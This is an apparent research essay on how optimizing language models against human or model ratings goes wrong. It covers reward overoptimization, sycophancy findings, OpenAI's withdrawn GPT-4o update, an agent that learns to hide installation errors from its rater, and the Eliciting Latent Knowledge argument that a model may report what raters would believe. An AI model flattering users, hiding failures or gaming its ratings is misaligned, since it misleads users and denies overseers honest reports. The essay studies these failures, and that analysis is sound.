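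They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. This suggests light tails, although no search could cover every possible text, and the scores are only indirect evidence about the errors in them.

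The fall in Gao's gold scores is puzzling if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because errors depend on the true goal. Answers that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that make them worse. They also allow that the OpenAI reward models Gao used might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The first explanation seems more relevant to human raters. A doctor who scores reports from 0 to 10 cannot make an error of 100 points, and Kwa and colleagues say that bounded rewards prevent the catastrophic case they describe. But a bounded scale does not protect against the one-in-1,000 report, which only has to be false and get the top rating. Even errors that average zero at every level of truth can cause trouble if they vary more on some reports than on others. In an example adapted from their paper, the doctor's errors have a standard deviation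 of 2 on reports whose truth score is within 1 of the average, and she makes no errors on any others. A very high rating then almost always goes to a middling report that she overrated by chance. However strongly the developer selects for high ratings, the expected truth score stays below 1, although the model sometimes writes much truer reports.

### Optimizing less

The obvious remedy is to stop optimizing before the downturn. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score that a model reached at a given KL distance from the initial model, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. With or without the penalty, the developer has to decide where to stop.

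One answer is to let the limit on KL divergence depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.41 between 1,000 comparisons and a million. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2%), but the square-root form fitted better for the larger ones. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a tighter limit wastes information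 in the data and a looser one risks overoptimization.

This helps when the reward model was trained on too few comparisons, but not when the doctor consistently overrates a certain kind of report, because more comparisons from her would train the reward model to reproduce her mistake more precisely. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Another approach is to select less greedily. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that choose among a model's answers without changing the model. In soft best-of-n, the developer picks a draft at random, with odds that increase with its rating. One setting controls how much the ratings matter, from not at all to always taking the highest-rated draft. They also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of drafts and keeps the best, and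 comes very close to the highest average reward possible at a given KL divergence. Their algorithm HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best setting for either method, or the best n for ordinary best-of-n.

One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was made wrong only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. From around 50 drafts, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, which used small reward models trained on another model's preferences, tuning again avoided the drop in true reward in the cases where one occurred. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

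Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns once. This would make the best n easy to find, but the theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose reports in the bottom half of ratings are false, those from there to the 99th percentile are true, those between the 99th and 99.99th are false, and those above that are true. The chance of delivering a true report is then 49% for a single draft, 92% for the best of 5, 6% for the best of 500 and 63% for the best of 10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical work with log-normal errors, although they were unsure how reliable it was. A developer who finds one peak should therefore be careful about assuming that the true reward does not turn again at larger n.

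*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends regularization, such as a penalty on KL divergence, and quantilization, which means choosing at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. In the one-in-1,000 example, a random pick from the top 2% of drafts is the false report 5% of the time and has an expected truth score of about 1.49, compared with 1.37 for best-of-n at its peak. Drawing more drafts does not make the false report more likely. But the developer needs to know that 2% is a sensible fraction, because if one in 50 drafts were the false report, those drafts would fill the entire top 2%.

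All of these choices are easier if someone has checked the truth of some reports without relying on the doctor's ratings. A developer who checked drafts at random would need to verify about 10,000 to find ten of the false reports. Checking the winners of best-of-100 would take far less work, because nearly one in ten of them is false. In a change of regime, even this may be impossible if nobody available can check the answer.

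### Persuasion and accuracy

The experiments with gold reward models measure approval or general quality. Studies of models that developers optimize to convince people can provide evidence about truth itself, by measuring how accurate those models are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade a total of 76,977 people on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

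Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the model's instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. Further training and changed instructions worked by getting models to retrieve and use information rapidly, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also systematically made it less accurate.

In ordinary conversation, someone who can produce many relevant facts usually knows the subject, so finding such a person convincing is a reasonable rule of thumb. The rule can fail when a model is under pressure to produce still more facts, because the model may run out of true ones that help its case while its listeners are still impressed by the quantity.

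The study shows that training or instructing a model to persuade people can make its claims less accurate, across hundreds of thousands of claims and without using a second reward model to measure truth. However, it is not direct evidence of an extremal effect. Its participants changed their political views, whereas raters judge whether a report is true, and an argument can persuade people without their checking any of its claims. In an extremal effect, mild optimization would also leave accuracy unharmed or improve it, and accuracy would decline only under stronger optimization. A drop in accuracy wherever persuasiveness rises could equally mean that the two conflict from the start.

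### Whether a model knows that the winning report is false

The discarded drafts can be evidence of what the model believes, both for the one-in-1,000 report and for random errors, so the developer could treat it as a warning when a single report contradicts the others and has a very high rating. This works less well after RLHF, because once training has made the false report common, the model's new drafts may all agree with it. The developer would have to sample reports from the frozen copy of the original model instead, and a difference between the two models' reports would still not show whether training had changed what the model believes or only what it says.

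For reports beyond the doctor's limit, agreement among drafts is weaker evidence. A model that has mastered the reweighting method may know that its argument for the drug is wrong. Another model may have learned only the method's vocabulary and have no belief about whether the argument holds. Both could write the same report and get the same rating from the doctor.

Knowing more may not protect a model from this kind of optimization. Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model gave better answers before optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and their reward model scores ended up exceeding their gold scores by almost the same amount. This is weak evidence, because the experiment compared only two sizes and did not test what the models believed, but it is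 the result we would expect if optimization follows the ratings regardless of what the model knows.

The persuasion results also leave open whether a model states a false figure because it has run out of facts it knows or because a figure it knows to be false is more convincing. Asking the model about each false claim again in neutral terms, as Ren and colleagues did in their test of honesty, would help distinguish these explanations.

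## Causal effects, where a report raises its rating without being truer

A causal effect occurs when someone raises a proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Ratings normally carry information about truth because the report and the doctor's opinion both depend on what happened to the patients, which determined the figures in the paper. The doctor read part of the paper and formed a belief about the drug, while the model read all of it and wrote a report. Her rating then depended on how well the report matched her belief and on how the model had written it.

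The truth affects the evidence, the evidence affects the rater's belief, and the rating depends on both that belief and the report. A match between the report and the doctor's belief is a sign that both are right, provided the model wrote the report from the paper. If it wrote the report from her belief instead, the two would match whatever the paper contained.

Suppose the developer asks yes-or-no questions about many trials. The doctor's belief is right on 80% of them and the model's draft is right on 90%, with independent errors. She approves a report whenever it matches her belief, so she approves 74% of the reports (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong). Of the reports she approves, 97% are true. If training teaches the model to write whatever she already believes, she will approve every report, but only 80% will be true.

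### Evidence, belief and measurement

A model can raise its rating by choosing which evidence the doctor sees. It could quote the fall from 15% to 12% reported in the abstract and leave out the table of deaths, and every sentence of its report could still be true. The model could also falsify the evidence, like a system that tampers with a security camera.

The model can also raise its rating by influencing what the doctor believes. It can agree with what she already thinks, or change her mind with an argument that would sound just as good if the drug were useless. If it had access to the file of ratings, it could also alter the measurement directly, changing a 5 to a 9 without affecting the evidence or her belief.

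Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal effect by where the regulator intervenes:

- Shared-cause intervention: the regulator changes something that influences both the goal and the metric.
- Intermediary intervention: the regulator changes something that lies between the goal and the metric.
- Metric manipulation: the regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes grades.

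Editing the file of ratings is metric manipulation. Fluent wording is close to metric manipulation when it raises the doctor's rating without changing what she believes about the drug. Choosing which evidence she sees and changing her beliefs are intermediary interventions, because evidence and belief both come between the truth and the rating in the causal chain.

Agreeing with a rater's existing belief fits the causal effect less well. The model changes its report and leaves her belief as it was, but the developer's goal is for the report to be true. Intervening on an intermediary need not affect the goal at all, whereas a model that gives up a true report in order to agree works against it.

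The match is also inexact about who intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher changing grades as causal only if the teacher is the regulator, and treat the case differently if the teacher is an agent with other goals. With rated reports, the developer's training produces the habit and the model carries it out. The effect is causal in their sense as long as it doesn't depend on the model having its own aims.

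### When every answer is competent

None of these routes is a shared-cause intervention. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of one, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests go up, but the correlation between them probably falls, because the pupils now differ less in a skill that helps on both tests.

For rated reports, the shared cause could be general competence. A competent model writes truer reports because it reads tables correctly, and it pleases the doctor because it writes clearly. Suppose a report's truth score is its competence plus other influences with a variance of 0.25, and its rating is its competence plus style with a variance of 0.5. If competence has a variance of 1 across reports, rating and truth correlate at 0.73. If training makes nearly every report competent and the variance of competence falls to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.22.

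The training did no harm here, and the reports improved. But before training, choosing a report rated one point higher gained 0.67 points of truth on average. Now it gains only 0.17, so choosing by rating mostly selects for style from here on.

### Whether sampling avoids the problem

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal effect. He thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where it would matter, and that where it did matter, the errors were easy to avoid. The yes-or-no questions can test his advice to sample instead of intervening, assuming each draft has an independent 90% chance of being right.

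| What the developer does | Delivered reports that the doctor approves | Delivered reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers one draft per question | 74% | 90% |
| Delivers that draft only if the doctor approves it | 100% | 97% |
| Delivers the best of 16 drafts per question | 96% | 84% |
| Trains the model to write what the doctor believes | 100% | 80% |

Garrabrant's advice works when the developer withholds every draft that the doctor rejects. That leaves the questions on which she and the model agree, and she is right about most of them. Best-of-16 is also pure sampling, but it does most of the damage that training does because it delivers an answer to every question, including the 20% that the doctor gets wrong. On 81% of those, at least one of the sixteen drafts repeats her mistake.

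The facts of a trial are fixed before the model writes its drafts, so choosing among drafts changes only the report, as an intervention would. Sampling protects the developer if it also determines which questions get answered. Mild selection can still help, since the better of two drafts is true 95% of the time.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that a mistake about causes can produce regressional or extremal effects if the regulator selects instead of intervening. Under their scheme, the false reports from best-of-16 would count as one of these, though the doctor makes the same mistakes either way.

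One can view RLHF as selecting among policies (rules for how a model acts or answers) or as intervening on what the rater reads. Even if RLHF is selection, it is safe only if the test measures the goal. If the test is the doctor's approval, a policy of telling her what she already believes would pass every time, even when she is wrong.

The selection reading still helps in working out which of a model's existing habits training will amplify. The intervention reading is more useful when the model's actions determine what the rater can see. Researchers since 2017 have used both readings and supplied the AI examples that Garrabrant lacked.

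### Sycophancy

People who ask a question often reveal what they think the answer is. A sycophantic model tells them what they already believe because agreement earns rewards. If the doctor mentions that she thinks the drug saves lives, the model answers "yes", although her remark has no bearing on how many patients died.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They ran four tests:

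- Feedback: the assistants judged arguments, poems and mathematical solutions more favourably when users claimed to like or to have written them, and less favourably when users disliked them.
- Challenges: after an answer, the user doubted it and asked if the assistant was sure. Assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
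- Suggestions: a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. GPT-4 resisted best.
- Repeated mistakes: users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although they could name the right poet when asked.

All five models are long out of date, but the study also looked for a cause in the human comparisons used for training. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features, and was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

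Sharma and colleagues also optimized responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. When they prefaced each response with a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, the same reward model picked more truthful answers. So the reward model could already distinguish true answers from false ones to some extent, but by default it gave truthfulness too little weight.

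Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. They examined three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

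| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in two of the three datasets it is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. The high figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena is an exception, perhaps partly because its voters are ordinary users choosing the answer they personally prefer.

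However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained on data full of valid claims could be rightly rewarded for agreeing with them and still learn that agreement in general is rewarded. This would be a causal effect of the kind Garrabrant described. Reports that agree with the user are mostly true in such data because the users are mostly right, but a model that learns to agree will not make its users right more often.

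Inappropriate agreement can also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge, using instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than under instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

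### How training amplifies agreement

Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer optimizes for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They treat ideal RLHF with a KL penalty as reweighting the answers that the original model already gives:

new probability of a report ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

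Here β measures optimization strength, and a weaker KL penalty means a larger β. The share of reports that agree with a user's false belief rises if, among the original model's drafts, the agreeing ones have a higher average weight e^(β × reward) than the correcting ones. When β is small, comparing their average rewards is enough. Best-of-n has a similar condition, but the weight depends on how a report's reward ranks among the drafts.

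Suppose agreeing always earns one point more than correcting. The table shows how often the trained model agrees.

| Drafts that agree before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues observe that amplification practically vanishes when the original model is confident of the right answer whatever the user thinks, because hardly any of its drafts agree with the user. This protects the model in the second row at β = 1 but no longer does at β = 10, so a model that almost always corrected the user before training can end up almost always agreeing.

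Under strong optimization, a few unusual reports can also reverse training's effect on agreement. Suppose agreeing reports always earn 1 point, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and the remaining 1%, which are exceptionally well argued, earn 3. Training then increases agreement at β = 2 but reduces it at β = 3, because stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring corrections.

The reward gap comes from the raters. For the usual kind of reward model, Shapira and colleagues show that agreement gets the higher average reward if the average log-odds of an agreeing report beating a correction are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. If nine in ten agreeing reports beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth, which is badly written, wins 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. Its average reward is still lower, because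 the strongly negative log-odds of the badly written report outweigh the slightly positive log-odds of the other nine.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, ratings should be most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. The 23.4% figure for Chatbot Arena fits this, since users there vote on answers to their own questions, but it is weak support because the three datasets differ in so many other ways.

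The experiments used questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to be accurate, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of questions. As predicted, increasing n in best-of-n sampling raised agreement on those questions and lowered it on the others. A model trained with RLHF also agreed more often than it had before that training.

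The 30–40% figure may overstate or understate how much the reward models favor agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone or to length, which the experiment did not control for. On most questions, the reward models rated the correction higher.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction to training, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any report that agrees with a false belief:

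penalty = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing drafts / average weight of correcting drafts)

The penalty is zero if this comes out negative. In the example with a one-point gap, the penalty is exactly one point, and the model that agreed 20% of the time before training still does afterwards. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the original model, the corrected one stays closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

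They did not test this minimal penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The minimal penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy, so the original 20% remains. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and strong optimization could exploit the detector's errors. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and a developer who knew this about the drug trial would have much less need of the doctor.

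### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations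 sometimes made the problem worse.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

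The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same measure as the training. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well. The testers' unease was more informative because it came from a different kind of judgment. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and that behaviour problems can block a release even when user trials look good.

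The episode is suggestive evidence about causes. It happened in a widely used product, and OpenAI had full access to the training process. But OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and its account includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

However careful she is, a doctor who reads only the abstract can't judge what it leaves out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters in a similar position. An AI agent does a task and sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only a log and rates the agent on what she believes probably happened. Ordinary RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to her, which may not be the one with the best results.

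In the simplest example, the agent installs a driver for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver adds 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, so the rater cannot tell whether the agent tried to install it. She dislikes hidden failures, so they subtract 1 more point.

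Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA the rater thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The agent has three options after installing the driver:

1. If it stops, the true result is worth 1. The rater sees a log without CUDA, gives equal weight to 1 point and to 1 − 6 = −5 points, and values it at −2.
2. If it installs CUDA and logs any errors, it gets 11 or −4 with equal chances, an average of 3.5. The rater sees what happened, so to her it is also worth 3.5.
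3. If it installs CUDA and hides any errors, it gets 11 or −5, an average of 3. The rater sees either a success worth 11 or a silent log that she values at −2, an average of 4.5.

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, although logging them gives better results. RLHF would teach it to log them only if the rater believed that a log without errors had more than a five-in-six chance of hiding a failure.

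Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with the best policy, it looks better to the rater and makes her overestimate the results by more on average. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5 points.

A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose an installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after the driver, for 1 point, but the rater values this at −4.4 because the log is silent. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, yet it looks better to her than stopping or hiding errors (about −2.9). The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy reduces how much the rater underestimates the results on average but makes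 the results worse.

They prove that the policy RLHF chooses must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the chosen policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the rater follows her beliefs consistently, so a real rater could do worse.

In the drug trial example, deceptive inflation resembles leaving the table of deaths out of the report, and overjustification resembles filling the report with a three-page proof that the model read every table, without answering the question. The comparison is limited because Lang and colleagues exclude cases in which the agent tells the rater what happened, so their agent can hide a failure but cannot write a report that denies it.

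The researchers also tried correcting for the rater's limited view, in small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs the training program knew exactly. The correction reached the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the hiding command, so the rater's choices could not reveal how much she valued each version. A developer working with real doctors would also have to estimate what they believe.

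### Whether a model that agrees knows better

Sharma and colleagues used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, and the assistants still repeated the user's misattribution. This is good evidence that a sycophantic model can have the right information. Answers that changed after a challenge are harder to interpret. The new answer may differ from what the model believes, but the model may also have taken the user's doubt as evidence, which is sometimes reasonable. Assistants also changed answers after stating high confidence in them, which makes the second explanation less convincing.

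Asking the question again without the doctor's remark would show whether the remark had changed the answer. This test, like the honesty test by Ren and colleagues, would miss a misconception that training had taught the model to repeat to everyone.

In the software example, the agent can mislead the rater without knowing whether there will be an error, because it adds the error-hiding command before the installation runs. A model could likewise learn to leave tables out of its reports without checking what they contain.

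A model that has read the table of deaths but reports only the fall from 15% to 12% has evidence that its report is misleading. But each sentence it writes is true and matches its beliefs, so a test for contradictions between a model's statements and its beliefs would not catch the omission.

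## Why training on ratings may teach a model to report what the rater would believe

A sycophantic model usually bases its answer on something the user has said. A more capable model might be able to work out what the doctor would conclude from the abstract, and report that, without any such hint. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that training could produce such a model even if every answer it learned from was correct.

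### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a reward model learns from their judgments, and the AI carries out a sequence that the reward model scores highly.

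Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly without representing the tampering in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues count this representation as knowledge because the predictor relies on it to make correct predictions.

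The obvious remedy is for the developer to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. People supply the right answers for simple situations, in which a weak AI runs the building and they can see everything that happens. The developer trains the reporter on these answers and hopes that it will also answer truthfully about situations that nobody can follow.

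Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state and describes it. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the actions and the footage would believe, and reports that. The first two rows of the table come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
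|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed where it was | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |
| A thief took it and left the camera alone | An empty pedestal | No | No |

The reporters give different answers only when the camera is hacked. Training can't correct the human simulator in that case, because the people who write the answers would believe the footage too.

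The same split can occur with drug trials. If an abstract gives the number of deaths, both kinds of model report what the deaths show. If the number appears only in a table that the doctor never opens, a direct translator answers that the drug does not save lives, and a human simulator answers that it does. The human simulator may have read the table correctly, and could show this by adding up the deaths for some other purpose.

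### The argument in four premises

Applied to ratings, the argument has four premises:

1. Raters make predictable errors, or face questions that they cannot judge.
2. A capable model can predict what the raters will believe.
3. During training, reporting what the raters will believe scores at least as well as reporting the truth.
4. Training finds the policy of predicting the raters.

It follows that the model's reports will match what the raters would believe, even where the model knows better.

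Christiano and colleagues present the last premise only as a possibility. They think it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce, and that this uncertainty is reason enough not to trust the method.

### What raters get wrong and whether a model can predict it

Raters may lack evidence, like the doctor who reads only the abstract, or they may have the evidence but be unable to interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser measurements to a person. The person receives the same data as the drone but can't tell an object's shape from it, while the drone may have a good idea of the shape.

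Language models already outdo raters on some tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers chose a task on which they expected models to be much better than people and had five annotators label examples. The labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. With a method that used no human labels, a model reached 80% accuracy, the same as with supervision on correct labels. Neither prompting with the annotators' labels nor commercial post-training brought out the model's full ability. The gap is probably smaller on most tasks, but the result shows that consistent raters can be wrong very often.

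A model that knows the right answer may still be bad at predicting what a mistaken person would answer. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with a particular misconception who then received feedback. A realistic student would change her answer if the feedback addressed her misconception and keep it otherwise. When the models failed to keep up the misconception, they mostly moved to the correct answer whether or not the feedback had addressed it. Further training made them imitate such students substantially more faithfully, including on a second set of questions with a different format. So a model may imitate a mistaken person poorly when it is only prompted to, but training can improve the imitation, and training on ratings rewards this skill.

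A rule as crude as "she believes the abstract" might predict most of the doctor's mistakes about trials, so the model doesn't need a complete picture of her either.

### What one predictable mistake does

Suppose the doctor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drug trials, and a developer trains a model on her answers. She gets ten wrong because the abstracts misled her. A direct translator that always knows the truth matches 990 of her answers. A human simulator that always predicts what she believes matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If her ten errors had been random slips instead, both models would have matched 990.

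*SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that work with both images and text, reports that label errors unrelated to the input leave the best policy unchanged up to substantial error rates, but that errors concentrated on the questions a model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes.

A few predictable mistakes by the doctor can strongly favour the human simulator. If training compared the two models by how probable each made the doctor's answers, and both models gave every answer with 99% confidence, each predictable mistake would multiply the odds in favour of the human simulator by 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three mistakes would multiply the odds by about 970,000, almost cancelling a million-to-one advantage that the direct translator had for other reasons. Real training follows this rule only loosely.

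Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn, then every "robustly capable" agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. An agent is robustly capable if its policy remains the best possible under the training objective however the environment changes. That is a strong assumption for a model trained on 1,000 questions. Such a model could match all of the doctor's answers by telling the truth except about the kind of abstract that fooled her. It would be dishonest on ten questions but might still be truthful about matters she could never judge.

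Models trained on flawed labels don't always copy the flaws. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews experiments in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The student can become more accurate than its teacher, so it doesn't copy all of the teacher's errors. But these students do worse than models trained on correct labels, and wrong labels given with high confidence can severely harm performance when the new questions differ from those in training.

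### Why flawless labels produce only a tie

If the doctor answers all 1,000 questions correctly, the human simulator no longer beats the direct translator. The two tie, because both match every answer. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to tell whether code is correct. As long as the engineer is right, the agent can do equally well by predicting whether the code works or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

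Their second theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may then produce the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents on some basis other than their answers, such as how they work internally.

Christiano and colleagues leave mistaken labels to an appendix because they think the tie is the deeper problem. They acknowledge that others see it differently, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected labelling errors to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful AI. A training method that favoured the direct translator when labels were perfect would also, they argue, tolerate some small number of errors. They suggest several ways to stay within that margin:

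- The developer penalizes an answer only if raters are confident that an alternative is clearly better, so an honest model loses nothing when they are unsure.
- An AI critic points out how a rater might be wrong, and the rater can then decline to judge.
- The developer finds a way to train on fewer labels. With 10,000 labels, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable, whereas a billion labels might require a rate of about one in a billion.
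- The developer looks for the few labels that do most to push the model towards simulating people, and then rechecks or discards them.

Christiano and colleagues think that raters could reach even the one-in-a-billion standard on questions where they are confident, especially with a critic's help. This seems optimistic for someone like the doctor, who can be confident because she doesn't know what the abstract leaves out. A critic could tell her about the table of deaths, unless its own training had led it to raise only objections that raters already find plausible.

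### Simplicity and computing cost

When two policies fit the training answers equally well, training may settle on whichever is simpler or takes less computation. At first sight, this favours the direct translator. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything, whereas the translator needs only a mapping from human concepts to parts of the predictor's state. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they lie inside the building.

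But the advantage may reverse as predictors become more complex. Translating into everyday terms takes more steps if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields than if it represents solid objects. A person's understanding of diamonds doesn't become more complex, so at some point copying the person could be simpler. The advantage in computing time may reverse too. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason through a person's beliefs from the beginning. But if the predictor's state has ten trillion parts, finding the answer there could take longer than reasoning as a person would.

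The human simulator may also be easier to learn because a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it probably already has a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. This seems especially likely for language models, which learn to predict what people write before anyone trains them on ratings. But learning from human writing may also have given them mostly human concepts, which would make direct translation easy. Christiano and colleagues allow for this possibility, but think models might become harder to understand as they surpass people.

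A developer could try to steer training away from the human simulator by penalizing something that only it does. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for such ideas and received 197 proposals. Some used the difference shown in the table above. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. The organizers objected that a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to invent varied stories that all fit the footage.

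Many of the organizers' objections assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. These objections show that a proposal could fail if this is true, but they provide no evidence that it is true of any actual model.

### From easy questions to hard ones

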